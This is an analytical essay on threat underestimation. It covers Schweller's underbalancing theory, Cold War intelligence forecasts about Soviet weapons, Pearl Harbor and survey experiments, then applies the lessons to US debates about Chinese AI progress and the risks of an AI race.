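# Underestimating threats: underbalancing, threat deflation and their use in AI debates

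## Why states fail to respond to threats: Schweller's theory of underbalancing

Scholars of international relations use "threat inflation" to mean judging or presenting a threat as greater than the evidence warrants. Standard examples are the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that American politicians feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist, and the case for invading Iraq in 2003, which Chaim Kaufmann examined in a 2004 article with the term in its title. Threat inflation can waste money, cause needless wars and lead rivals to arm in reply. Threat deflation is the opposite error, judging or presenting a threat as smaller than the evidence warrants, and far fewer scholars have studied it. Those who have repeatedly ask when dismissing a danger does more harm than exaggerating one.

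"Threat deflation" has no settled scholarly definition, and people use it for largely unrelated failures. A government may sincerely underestimate a danger. It may judge the danger correctly but play it down in public, to calm voters or protect a budget. Or it may acknowledge the danger openly and still do too little. These failures need different remedies, because better intelligence helps a government that has misjudged its enemy but not one that knows the facts and cannot get a tax through parliament.

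The best-developed theory in this area deals mainly with governments that do too little about threats. Randall Schweller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, coined the term "underbalancing" for this. *Unanswered Threats* (Schweller, 2004), an article in *International Security*, set out the argument, and his book of the same name followed in 2006. He includes states that fail to recognise a danger, but considers this the least common failure. More typically, he writes, threatened countries see the danger and do not react, and more typically still they react in "paltry and imprudent ways".

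### The prediction that states will balance

Balancing means responding to a dangerous state by building arms, forming alliances or both. Structural realists, of whom Kenneth Waltz is the best known, expect states to do this routinely when another state grows dangerously strong, because no world government protects them and each has to look after its own survival. They treat each state as a single coherent actor and give domestic politics little weight, so they expect two states in the same position to behave in much the same way.

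Schweller thinks that this prediction fails more often than it succeeds, because states are rarely coherent actors. In E-International Relations' *Review* of the book (2012), R. McKay Stangler quotes his central complaint: "Structural imperatives rarely, if ever, compel leaders to adopt one policy over another". Somebody has to decide to rearm, find the money and persuade the people who will pay, and domestic opponents can block or weaken the policy at each step. Schweller thinks his colleagues gave underbalancing so little attention for two reasons. Scholars like to help with urgent security problems, which during the Cold War meant obvious escalation, and anyone who wrote about states doing too little risked being accused of using the "Munich analogy", the comparison of every compromise with the 1938 surrender to Hitler.

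Schweller's theory belongs to a school called neoclassical realism. In their *Introduction* to a 2009 volume on the school, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman describe an imperfect "transmission belt" between outside pressures and the policies that governments choose. They hold that international outcomes roughly follow the distribution of power over the long term. In the shorter term, leaders have considerable latitude, and how well they use it depends on what their institutions and societies allow. Waltz, as they note, repeatedly said that he was explaining broad patterns and had no theory of foreign policy, so a list of governments that failed to balance in a given decade does not refute him. But structural realists leave the short term unexplained, and a state can disappear in that time.

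### What counts as underbalancing

The definition is stricter than the everyday sense of the word. In the wording Stangler quotes, a state underbalances only when it fails to balance, or balances inefficiently, against a dangerous aggressor that cannot be appeased, and when the state's own efforts are essential to deterring or defeating that aggressor.

Each condition excludes some conduct from underbalancing. If concessions would have satisfied the rival, making them was sensible diplomacy. If other countries were strong enough to stop the aggressor alone, a state that stood aside was passing the buck, which may be selfish but is not necessarily foolish. Schweller classes buck-passing as "nonbalancing", along with diplomacy and keeping one's distance. He takes a similar view of a world with one overwhelmingly strong power, where other states do not balance because they are too weak and because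 they think their own well-being depends on the leader's. Overbalancing, the opposite error, is arming or allying against a state wrongly believed to be aggressive.

Most of these conditions concern the aggressor and the wider balance of forces, and none concerns what leaders knew. A cabinet can therefore underbalance even when it acts reasonably on the information it has. A cabinet that ignores good intelligence about a rival can also avoid being classed as underbalancing if the rival turns out to have been open to a deal.

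### Willingness and ability

Schweller explains underbalancing by four features of domestic politics. Two of them bear mainly on whether a state is willing to balance.

Elite consensus means that policymakers agree that a problem exists, on what kind of problem it is and on how to remedy it. They can disagree about any of these. Ministers who agree that a neighbour is hostile may still disagree about the cost of responding, or about whether to respond with an army or a treaty.

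Elite cohesion is how united a country's leaders are in general, not just on one issue. They may be divided along partisan, religious, ideological or bureaucratic lines. When these divisions are deep, factions use foreign policy against each other in the struggle for office. They rank the country's enemies differently and want different allies, and in the worst case some politicians collaborate with the enemy to advance their own agenda.

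The other two features affect a state's ability to respond, above all its ability to extract money and soldiers from society. Social cohesion is the solidarity that makes people accept sacrifice for a common defence. Schweller expects well-integrated societies to balance and fragmented ones to underreact, and he thinks extreme fragmentation can end in surrender or civil war. Government or regime vulnerability is the weakness of rulers who lack legitimacy. Such rulers have trouble collecting taxes and may fear their own mobilised army more than the foreign one. Population and industry matter less than realists assume if the government cannot turn them into military force.

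Schweller derives five causal schemes from these four variables, each describing how domestic weakness leads to underbalancing. In the third, for example, social fragmentation and a vulnerable regime combine in a state that may be close to breaking up, whose rulers have little to spare for a foreign enemy. He illustrates the schemes with episodes as different as Wilhelmine Germany and the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. His account of the invasion adds psychology to an otherwise political theory. Schweller counts Stalin among the leaders whose strong wish for peace biases their reading of the evidence, making an attack seem more remote than it is. Such misjudgement can occur without a divided elite.

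### France between the wars

France in the 1930s is the clearest worked example. Luke Herrington follows Schweller's account of it in a second E-International Relations review from the same month.

Class and ideology divided French society, and these divisions carried over into the institutions of the Third Republic, the parliamentary regime that lasted until 1940. Herrington counts thirty-five changes of prime minister and twenty-four other ministry changes. Cabinets that changed so often were poorly placed to plan several years of rearmament, let alone ask voters to pay for it.

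The leadership then divided over Hitler. Optimists believed he was only grandstanding. Realists thought only the threat of war would stop him. Pessimists largely agreed with the realists about the danger, but were willing to let Germany have Eastern Europe if this kept the peace in the West. Better information would not have fixed French strategy, because only the optimists had misjudged the threat, and the other two groups still wanted opposite policies.

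France responded with a mixture of balancing, appeasement, buck-passing and bandwagoning, the term for siding with the stronger state. Schweller describes France as "politically incapable of choosing sides", and so unable to build a reliable system of alliances. It would not join Poland in balancing against Germany unless Britain intervened too, and Britain would not. France had a split society, a shaky regime, a fragmented elite and no agreed policy, so all four variables in the theory predict underbalancing. This makes France a vivid illustration of the theory but a rather poor test of it, because we can't tell which of the four mattered most.

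Britain fits the theory less well because it was far less divided. British policymakers refused to risk domestic stability for external security. They avoided continental alliances, partly because they feared that alliance politics would dictate domestic policy. They strengthened the Royal Air Force and anti-aircraft defences as a half measure against bombing raids. After the Great Depression, the public wanted social programmes and would not accept a large rise in military spending. Politicians eventually agreed that Germany was a threat but split over how to respond. One group favoured a firmer version of appeasement, and the other favoured Winston Churchill's plan for a grand alliance with France and the Soviet Union. Schweller also gives considerable weight to Neville Chamberlain's electoral interest in a peaceful settlement.

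According to Herrington, Schweller draws the lesson that consensus about policy does not guarantee balancing. That seems right, but it weakens his conclusion that incoherent, fragmented states are the most likely to underbalance. In the 1930s, a badly fragmented state and a fairly coherent one both underbalanced. The two governments shared a fear of what serious rearmament would do at home.

### The other cases

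Comparing France with itself between 1877 and 1913 gives better evidence. Until 1898, at least six elite groups were at odds, and republicans and anticlericals resisted defence spending because they feared it would help the Church and the royalists return to power. After 1898, the Church and the royalists lost their influence, the economy grew quickly, and France balanced against Germany much more seriously. The country and its rival are the same in both periods, so the domestic change is a plausible cause. Economic growth weakens the comparison a little, since a richer France could have afforded more soldiers under any politics. The earlier period also may not count as underbalancing, because Germany did not attack France during it, and it is not obvious that the Germany of the 1880s was the unappeasable aggressor that the definition requires.

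In the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870), Brazil and Argentina, both internally divided, failed to balance against small, cohesive Paraguay, whose leader Francisco Solano López went to war with both and lost. Stangler calls the chapter on this war the weakest in Schweller's book and finds the causal scheme an imperfect fit. Herrington thinks Schweller's focus is somewhat misplaced, because he dwells on Paraguay although its neighbours did the underbalancing.

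### Why erring towards alarm is no answer

Schweller thinks the right response to a rising power depends on whether its aims are limited or revolutionary and on how much risk it will accept. He therefore does not advise states to assume the worst in every case. A state with limited aims wants particular changes and may settle once it has them, while a revolutionary state wants to overturn the international order, and concessions encourage it to go further.

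Established powers therefore have to recognise which type they face, and Schweller says governments often get this wrong "with disastrous consequences in real time". A revolutionary power keeps making gains if they underestimate it, while overestimating a power with limited aims may lead to hostility that turns it into a revolutionary one. As an example of groundless alarm, he cites Wilhelmine Germany's dread of a preventive attack by the British navy, which he considers wildly irrational.

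Efforts to overcome underbalancing can also produce threat inflation, because a leader who cannot get a proportionate response from a reluctant public is tempted to exaggerate the threat. Schweller's last chapter asks what would overcome the timidity of states in an age of mass politics, and his example of a state that mobilises very effectively is the fascist state. Stangler notes that Schweller is not recommending fascism, but finds the choice curious. The problem also arises in milder settings. In Thomas Christensen's study of China and the United States early in the Cold War, as Taliaferro and colleagues summarise it, both governments pursued overly competitive policies in secondary regions to win broad domestic support for policies they needed in primary ones. On Christensen's account, the hostility between the two countries was partly an unintended result.

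### Matters of degree and hindsight

Reviewers mostly liked *Unanswered Threats*. Resnick (2007) called it insightful and elegantly written. But the theory is hard to apply strictly because all four variables are matters of degree. A researcher has to decide, for example, how many factions make an elite "fragmented" or how unpopular a government must be before it counts as vulnerable. Because every country has some divisions, someone who already knows that a state underbalanced can nearly always find one to blame.

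A later application shows the problem from another side. Sok (2024), in *The Philippines' Changing Foreign Policy Strategy toward China and the United States*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, used the four variables to explain why the Philippines under President Rodrigo Duterte first courted China, despite Chinese attacks on its vessels, and later moved back towards its American alliance. Sok found that all four had some influence and that government vulnerability and social cohesion mattered most. Those are the two variables that Schweller ties to ability. In his account of France in the 1930s the paralysis comes from a fragmented elite, which he ties to willingness. Both findings may be correct. But a theory that lets the weight shift from case to case needs a rule for when it shifts, or it is closer to a checklist. (It is a useful checklist, and Sok's thesis is a fair sign that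 other people can pick it up and use it.)

Stangler's deeper objection is that underbalancing is easy to diagnose once the outcome is known. Schweller concedes much of this, writing that without hindsight "it is often a very tricky business to infer intentions from behavior", but he maintains that his framework gives analysts a tool they can use in real time. Stangler is not quite persuaded. He also points out that Schweller wavers over Chamberlain's judgement of Hitler, first excusing it as neither misperception nor naivety, then condemning it as hubris a paragraph later.

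Schweller's answer works for half of his theory. An analyst does not need hindsight to see that a parliament is deadlocked or that a regime is afraid of its own army, so the four variables can support a forecast that a given state will respond weakly if a threat arises. They don't help the analyst decide whether the threat is real. That judgement is part of the definition of underbalancing, through the words "dangerous" and "unappeasable", and it is easy to make about the 1930s because everybody now knows what Hitler wanted. The choice of cases makes this worse. A study of underbalancing leaves out a divided country that did little about a neighbour who proved harmless. Its inaction looks like prudence, though the same domestic weakness may have caused it. An analyst in 1934 could have counted the French cabinets and predicted a weak response. How much harm that would do depended on Hitler's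 intentions, and Churchill and Chamberlain disagreed about those for years.

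## What forecasts, surprise attacks and experiments show about underestimation

Forecasts are better evidence than the 1930s of whether governments more often underestimate or overestimate threats, because people study the 1930s for a famous case of governments leaving a real threat unanswered. Others can later check a written forecast that gives a number and a date, and American officials left many such forecasts about the Soviet Union. They both overestimated and underestimated the threat, sometimes within a year or two.

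### When the Soviet Union would get the bomb

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares what well-placed Americans had expected. They included General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb, and the physicists Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe, Frederick Seitz and Arthur Compton.

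| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | In up to 10 years at a peacetime pace (1955) |
| Szilard | October 1945 | In about 6 years (1951) |
| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years (1960–65) |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | In 5 years (1951) |
| Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

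All of them predicted too late a date. The test took place less than a year after the CIA's forecast, about ten months before the earliest date in that forecast and almost four years before the date it gave as probable.

The people with the most access to secrets tended to predict the latest dates for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew that a trust under his control held 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Most other forecasters could not allow for this because it was a closely guarded secret. As an engineer, he also thought the hard part was building the industry, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues between the wars and thought them capable of working out the science.

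Groves was right that scarce uranium and wrecked industry would slow the Soviet project more than anything else. But uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once people looked for it, and Stalin could strip factories from Eastern Europe and deprive the civilian economy of resources the project needed. Groves also seems to have ignored the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, although he knew more about them than the other forecasters did. The physicists' forecasts were closer partly by luck, because the science was the only part of the project that state terror couldn't speed up.

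Most forecasters did not say whether "having the bomb" meant knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile. This vagueness made it easy to keep saying "five years". People who said it in 1945 said it again in 1947 and 1949, each time meaning five years from then. It was reassuring that many informed people gave the same number, but Gordin points out that their reasons differed and sometimes conflicted.

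Underestimates soon gave way to overestimates. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, but according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's military estimates, the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. Garthoff also describes a series of worst-case estimates of when the Soviet Union would be ready to attack the West. They usually put the date one and a half to two years ahead, and it kept receding, just as forecasts before 1949 had always put the Soviet bomb five years away.

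### Three errors about Soviet missiles

The "missile gap" was the largest overestimate. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile able to reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The actual number in 1961 was four. That year Air Force intelligence was still forecasting up to 1,450 by mid-1966, until satellite photographs settled the matter. Garthoff blames a lack of information and a habit of assuming the worst without it. Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower figures, so the error was avoidable with the evidence available.

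Over the same years, the agencies underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would aim at Europe. In 1960 they expected it to stop at about 250 medium- and intermediate-range launchers, but it built 709. American analysts had assumed that Soviet planners shared their preoccupation with intercontinental war.

Then the ICBM forecasts became too low. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints a 1976 essay in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the popular belief that American exaggeration drove the arms race. He took the 51 long-range predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that Secretaries of Defense had given Congress between 1962 and 1972, most of them ranges, and compared them with what the Soviet Union had actually deployed. The midpoint of the range was too high only twice, and even the top of the range was too low in 42 of the 51 cases.

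The size of the shortfall depends on whether one measures total missiles or only new ones. Wohlstetter gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every year that the enemy will add 10 missiles, while the enemy adds 100. In the first year the forecast total is 10 and the true total is 100. By the tenth year the forecast total is 910, because it includes the 900 missiles already built, and the true total is 1,000. The forecast now looks 91 per cent accurate, although the forecaster still predicts only a tenth of the new missiles. Wohlstetter therefore excluded the missile silos that officials already knew were finished or under construction, and compared only the additions they predicted with what the Soviet Union went on to build. The predicted additions averaged about a third of the actual ones, and the forecasts got worse over time.

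He thought officials were partly overcorrecting for the missile gap, which had embarrassed them in public. In January 1964 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned Congress that recent estimates of Soviet ICBMs had been consistently too high. The midpoint of his own forecast for 1967 turned out to be 120 silos too low. Many officials also believed that the Soviet Union wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. The intelligence agencies' own estimates, which Garthoff lists year by year, show the same pattern. In 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970, and it had 1,371.

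The 51 predictions in Wohlstetter's series are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from one department, covered three kinds of weapon and repeated much the same assumption every year. That makes them closer to one repeated mistake than to 51 independent ones. The series also begins just after the missile gap ended. It refutes the claim Wohlstetter was disputing, that American officials always exaggerated, but it can't show that they usually underestimated.

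The low forecasts helped cause the next alarm. Analysts who had watched the Soviet force outgrow their predictions began to ask what it was for. In the late 1970s, many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in the 1980s, when a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all American ICBMs in their silos. They argued that an American president would then have lost the weapons best able to hit Soviet silos, and would not dare to attack Soviet cities because the Soviet Union could attack American cities in return.

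The fear depended on how accurate Soviet missiles were, since a warhead has to land very close to a hardened silo to destroy it. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, checked the American figures against Soviet archives. The usual measure of accuracy is the radius within which half the warheads land. For the improved missiles that the Soviet Union began testing in 1977, American intelligence estimated a radius of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, using their own flight tests, estimated 350 to 400 metres. The American agencies had already overestimated the accuracy of the previous generation, and their error grew after 1976, when Team B, a panel of outside experts reviewing their work, argued that the missiles were more accurate than the agencies had said.

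By 1981 American intelligence agencies were reporting that two Soviet warheads would have a 75 to 80 per cent chance of destroying a missile silo. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that capability in 1991. Even a perfect strike would have left American submarines and bombers able to destroy most of the Soviet economy. Fear of a Soviet strike still helped win support for new American missiles and the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme.

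Analysts were generally best at estimating things a satellite could photograph. By the 1970s they knew how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and even in the 1960s their forecasts for the next year or two were mostly right. They did badly at estimating missile accuracy and long-term Soviet plans, where they had to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and the prevailing assumption changed from decade to decade.

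### Pearl Harbor and the memory of surprise

Surprise attacks look like the clearest evidence of underestimation. The classic study is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, Albert's wife and a historian of intelligence. As Zarate and Sokolski recount, she found that the United States had plenty of relevant information before Japan attacked its fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. The problem was that it also had a great many irrelevant reports. She called the useful warnings signals and the rest noise. Analysts scattered across the armed services had to pick out a few faint signals from many reports pointing elsewhere, and some warnings that later seemed unmistakable were ambiguous at the time, or even inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii.

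Her account is a good defence against hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. It also explains why the advice to take warnings more seriously has serious drawbacks. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 alarming reports a year and one is real. A filter that catches nine in ten real warnings and wrongly passes only one in twenty of the others still produces about 50 false alarms a year. Loosening the filter catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, and readers who have seen 50 false alarms may not act on the next report.

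Sometimes analysts have good information but fail to judge an adversary's intentions correctly. Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. Reconnaissance flights found the missiles before they were all in place, so the misjudgement did not end in a surprise attack. Garthoff writes that the agencies also watched Soviet forces gather before the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979, but could not say whether Moscow would use them.

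John Mueller, a political scientist who wrote *Overblown* (2006) and *Atomic Obsession* (2010), replies that the memory of shocks like Pearl Harbor led Americans determined never to be surprised again to exaggerate one threat after another for decades, from the Soviet Union to terrorists. US intelligence estimates from the early 1950s fit this account well. In December 1950 the intelligence agencies would not rule out that the Soviet Union had already decided on a general war, and it took them until January 1952 to agree that it was unlikely to start one that year.

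Some evidence supports the mechanism too. In *Bad World*, Johnson and Tierney (2019) counted 105 historical analogies in a book by the historian Ernest May on how American leaders use the past. Leaders referred to failures they wanted to avoid in 87 of them, and to successes they wanted to copy in only 18. But memory can't be the whole explanation. Many officials who underestimated Soviet missiles in the 1960s were old enough to remember Pearl Harbor, though they also remembered the more recent embarrassment of the missile gap.

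### What experiments and surveys add

Experiments, unlike historical cases, can hold the danger constant. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing took part in an experiment on the sense of power, the feeling of control that comes with being stronger than others. They imagined leading a country whose neighbour was six months from a nuclear bomb and had a 10 per cent chance of eventually using it against them. Half learned that their country was much more powerful and that a strike had a 90 per cent chance of destroying the neighbour's programme. The others learned that the two countries were about equally powerful and that a strike had a 10 per cent chance of destroying it. The stronger group rated the threat an estimated 0.25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10.

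A similar experiment with 1,434 American adults in May 2024 added a group leading a weaker country. Compared with that group, participants leading a strong country were more inclined to think the neighbour aggressive (by 0.24 on a seven-point scale) and much keener to attack (by 1.21 on a ten-point scale). The proposed explanation is that power makes people rely more on gut feeling, which tends towards suspicion. In a 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite, those who thought Russia's power had grown also saw more threat from the United States, NATO and Ukraine. The survey shows only a correlation, but its respondents were closer to real decisions.

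These results show that strength can raise fear even when the stated danger stays the same. They don't show whether the strong were inflating the threat or the weak were deflating it, because nobody knows what score a 10 per cent risk of nuclear attack deserves. If the effect holds for governments, weak states may underbalance because their leaders feel less threatened, a cause that has little to do with divided elites.

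In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, mostly while they were studying at defence colleges. The officials made 63,130 judgements of how likely various statements were to be true. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance, it was true 57 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

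Friedman also found that officials tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Some had to estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 pairs they added up to 110. Friedman thinks this may contribute to threat inflation, and gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq imported before the 2003 war. The tubes were for conventional rockets, but American analysts concentrated on whether they were for enriching uranium, when they should have weighed that against other uses.

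But a tendency to say yes can also make officials too optimistic. An official who is too ready to believe that Russia will attack may be just as ready to believe that it will accept a ceasefire, if asked. The bias inflates threats when agencies mostly ask about threats, which they usually do. The survey also measured quick intuitions, and careful analysis may produce different results. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which Friedman cites, found the analysts underconfident. Intuitions can also improve. Officials who spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence made noticeably more accurate judgements.

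Johnson and Tierney make the broadest case that people overestimate threats. They argue that people have a negativity bias, a largely unconscious tendency to give bad information more weight than good. In laboratory studies, people find an angry face among happy ones faster than the reverse. The bias probably helped our ancestors survive, since missing a predator was worse than missing a meal. In international politics, they say, it leads governments to focus on signs of hostility and overlook signs of goodwill. They think clear cases of underestimated threats are rare compared with cases of overestimated ones.

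They give many examples of exaggeration but don't count both exaggerations and underestimates, and Wohlstetter's count showed a decade of underestimates. A universal human bias also doesn't easily explain why the same government's estimates were far too high in 1960 and far too low in 1965.

They also reject the idea that states exaggerate threats on purpose as a sensible precaution, because they see little or no sign of this in leaders' archives. Garthoff describes something close to it among intelligence officers, some of whom leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to unnecessary precautions. At least part of the inflation in Cold War estimates was therefore a policy, which is easier to change than an instinct.

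### Seeing a threat and acting on it

On balance, this evidence suggests that inflating threats is a more common error of perception than underestimating them, though no one has measured by how much. It is much weaker evidence about how governments respond to the threats they perceive. Schweller's theory is mostly about governments that see a danger and still do too little, and an official's survey score can't show whether parliament will pay for an army.

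Exaggerating a threat can weaken the response to it. Albert Wohlstetter noted that the larger a threat seems, the more futile a response may seem. McNamara used this reasoning against building a large missile defence, arguing that the Soviet Union could overwhelm it by adding more missiles.

Britain in the 1930s may be another example. British officials feared that German bombers would obliterate London, and they overestimated the likely damage by a factor of twenty-five. Johnson and Tierney count this fear among the causes of appeasement. They also note that some historians think Chamberlain's government understood the danger from Hitler and was buying time to rearm. If those historians are right, British ministers judged Hitler fairly well but gave way at Munich partly because they greatly overestimated his air force.

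## The argument that the United States underestimates China's AI

In December 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that few Americans had heard of, released two AI models, V3 and R1. It claimed that R1 beat one of OpenAI's reasoning models on several tests, and that its models had cost far less to develop than those of the leading American laboratories. Within days its app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries.

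### The DeepSeek surprise

Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and many leading American AI developers said they were surprised by DeepSeek's releases, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The releases contradicted the belief that Chinese developers could only imitate. For a while, they also cast doubt on the belief that advanced AI needed the huge computing budgets of the American companies.

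The article lists signs that anyone could have found. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek admiringly since its founding in 2023. They had described its ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and had even reported the size of its new office, 1,950 square metres. SemiAnalysis, a private research firm, had published several articles about DeepSeek's capabilities. The company's home city, Hangzhou, runs China's largest "computing voucher" scheme, which reimburses model developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year for computing power. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024.

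The author concludes that American intelligence agencies had probably done some initial research but had not warned policymakers what DeepSeek's work might mean, because they still focus mostly on traditional security threats. The author's proposals include regular assessments of foreign technology and looser rules on talking to American companies, since analysts who want to call one must first meet requirements designed for foreign intelligence collection.

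This is a reasonable complaint, but the evidence for it is thin. The agencies' work is mostly secret, so the author has to infer what they missed from what officials said afterwards, and officials can claim to be surprised by something they were warned about. The signs are also clearer in hindsight, as the author admits. Plenty of start-ups that failed must have had flattering profiles and a large office, and an analyst in 2023 would have had to pick DeepSeek out from them. Roberta Wohlstetter found the same problem of signals and noise in the intelligence before Pearl Harbor. SemiAnalysis's articles are better evidence, because specialists wrote them in advance and covered what DeepSeek could do.

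### Scale and intentions

Kurt Campbell, a former Deputy Secretary of State, and Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, made a broader argument in "Underestimating China", a 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Explaining the argument in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Doshi said American opinion about China swings too fast to base a strategy on. Around 2020, many people thought the United States was in decline and China was booming. Two years later, China's economy had failed to rebound from its COVID restrictions, an American company had launched ChatGPT, and many of the same people thought China could not keep up.

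Campbell and Doshi prefer to look at scale, the ability to turn a country's size into useful results. In about 25 years, China's share of world manufacturing rose from 6 per cent to nearly 32 per cent, while the American share fell from 30 per cent to 15. China has serious weaknesses, but Doshi writes in *Balancing a Bigger China* that its shrinking population may not matter much for another ten to fifteen years. He and Campbell want the United States and its allies to pool their industry and technology, since together they have more than twice China's economic output after adjusting for prices.

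Their argument applies better to steel and ships than to AI. China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run data centres, but computing power is one of the few kinds of scale in which the United States is far ahead.

ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, argued for action as a form of insurance. He said that even someone who gives the pessimists about China a 50 per cent chance of being right should want to insure against the other 50 per cent. Doshi agreed. This makes Doshi's argument much easier to defend, because he only has to show that China might succeed, not that it will. But the argument then depends on how much the United States would have to spend or give up to insure itself.

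Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, call Campbell and Doshi's article a "timely corrective" to American hubris, but think it shares a fault with the writing it criticises. They argue that people who warn against underestimating China and people who warn against exaggerating its strength both focus on its capabilities and pay too little attention to its goals.

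Scobell and He's example of underestimation is the trade war of 2025. The Trump administration imposed tariffs of 125 per cent in April, expecting China to give in because it depends on exports. Beijing retaliated with its own tariffs and with restrictions on rare earths, because its leaders feared looking weak at home more than the economic damage, and by the end of October the two sides had agreed a truce. On Taiwan, Scobell and He think Washington makes the opposite error and overestimates Beijing's intentions. If they are right, the United States is both underestimating and overestimating China, and the claim that it "underestimates China" is too crude to guide policy.

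### Races that were not races

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, worried about the opposite mistake. He described two occasions when brilliant and well-meaning Americans rushed to build weapons because they wrongly believed a rival was doing the same: the missile gap and the Manhattan Project. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project for fear of a German atomic bomb, although Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. He also mentions the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s, which Moscow expanded partly because it wrongly assumed that the United States was cheating on the treaty banning such weapons.

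He feared that AI researchers would one day support a similar sprint against China, and asked them to first be highly confident that China was sprinting too. They could look for top researchers who suddenly stop publishing, for example, or track where computing power is going.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, applied the same history to warnings of an "AI gap" with China. It called some of them "frothier" than the facts justified, because the United States and its allies still dominated the supply of advanced chips, influential AI research and AI talent. It also pointed out that a country can fake progress in AI more easily than it can fake a missile, so a rival may spend heavily to match something that doesn't exist.

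The article has held up only in part. It was right about chips, and it warned Americans against complacency. But DeepSeek made real progress, and anyone who had concluded in 2022 that Chinese developers would stay far behind would have been as surprised as the officials were.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher who was about to publish a report on military AI, commented on Belfield's post that he suspected some hindsight bias in it. He asked what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct and a murderous regime had been the first to get nuclear weapons. He added that in 1957 the Soviet Union did seem about to dominate in rockets. When nobody knows what an adversary can do or intends to do, he wrote, it is "not obvious" that scepticism is the right response, and people should weigh the possible outcomes instead. By that standard, he thought the decision to build the bomb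 was right at the time.

Belfield largely agreed. He had already written that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew, and he now called American actions in 1939–42 and 1957–59 defensible. But he drew two lessons from that. Accurate information would have been very useful in 1942 and 1957, and when it did arrive, in 1944 and 1961, the build-up continued anyway. (Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter.)

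Another reader objected that Belfield had drawn general lessons from two overestimates and mentioned only in passing underestimates such as the forecasts that the Soviet bomb would come later than it did. Belfield accepted that two cases could not show which error is more common, but he had meant them as a warning to check estimates.

### When acting on an uncertain threat pays

A simple rule captures Ruhl's advice to weigh outcomes. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, L the loss if it is real and nobody acts, r the share of that loss that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting. Acting pays if

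p × r × L > C

In other words, p has to be greater than C ÷ (r × L). For illustration, if the loss would be 100, and acting costs 1 and averts a fifth of the loss, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5 per cent. A government that puts the probability above 5 per cent should then act even if it thinks the threat is probably imaginary, which is the logic of Schneider's insurance.

Now suppose acting also creates a 5 per cent chance of some other disaster that would cost 100. This raises the expected cost by 5, to 6, and the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 20, or 30 per cent.

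An AI race could plausibly add a danger of this kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three risks of racing to build AI far more capable than people. The United States might lose the race. The race might start a war, because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Developers in a hurry would also have less time to make their systems safe, so people could lose control of them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop work that looks harmless, but think it might take the risk if the rival seemed close to winning.

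In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that people who favour a race to superintelligence can't easily dismiss the dangers of war and loss of control. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would let the first country to build it defeat any other. If so, that country's rivals have good reason to attack before it succeeds, and a system able to defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic for its own makers if they lost control of it.

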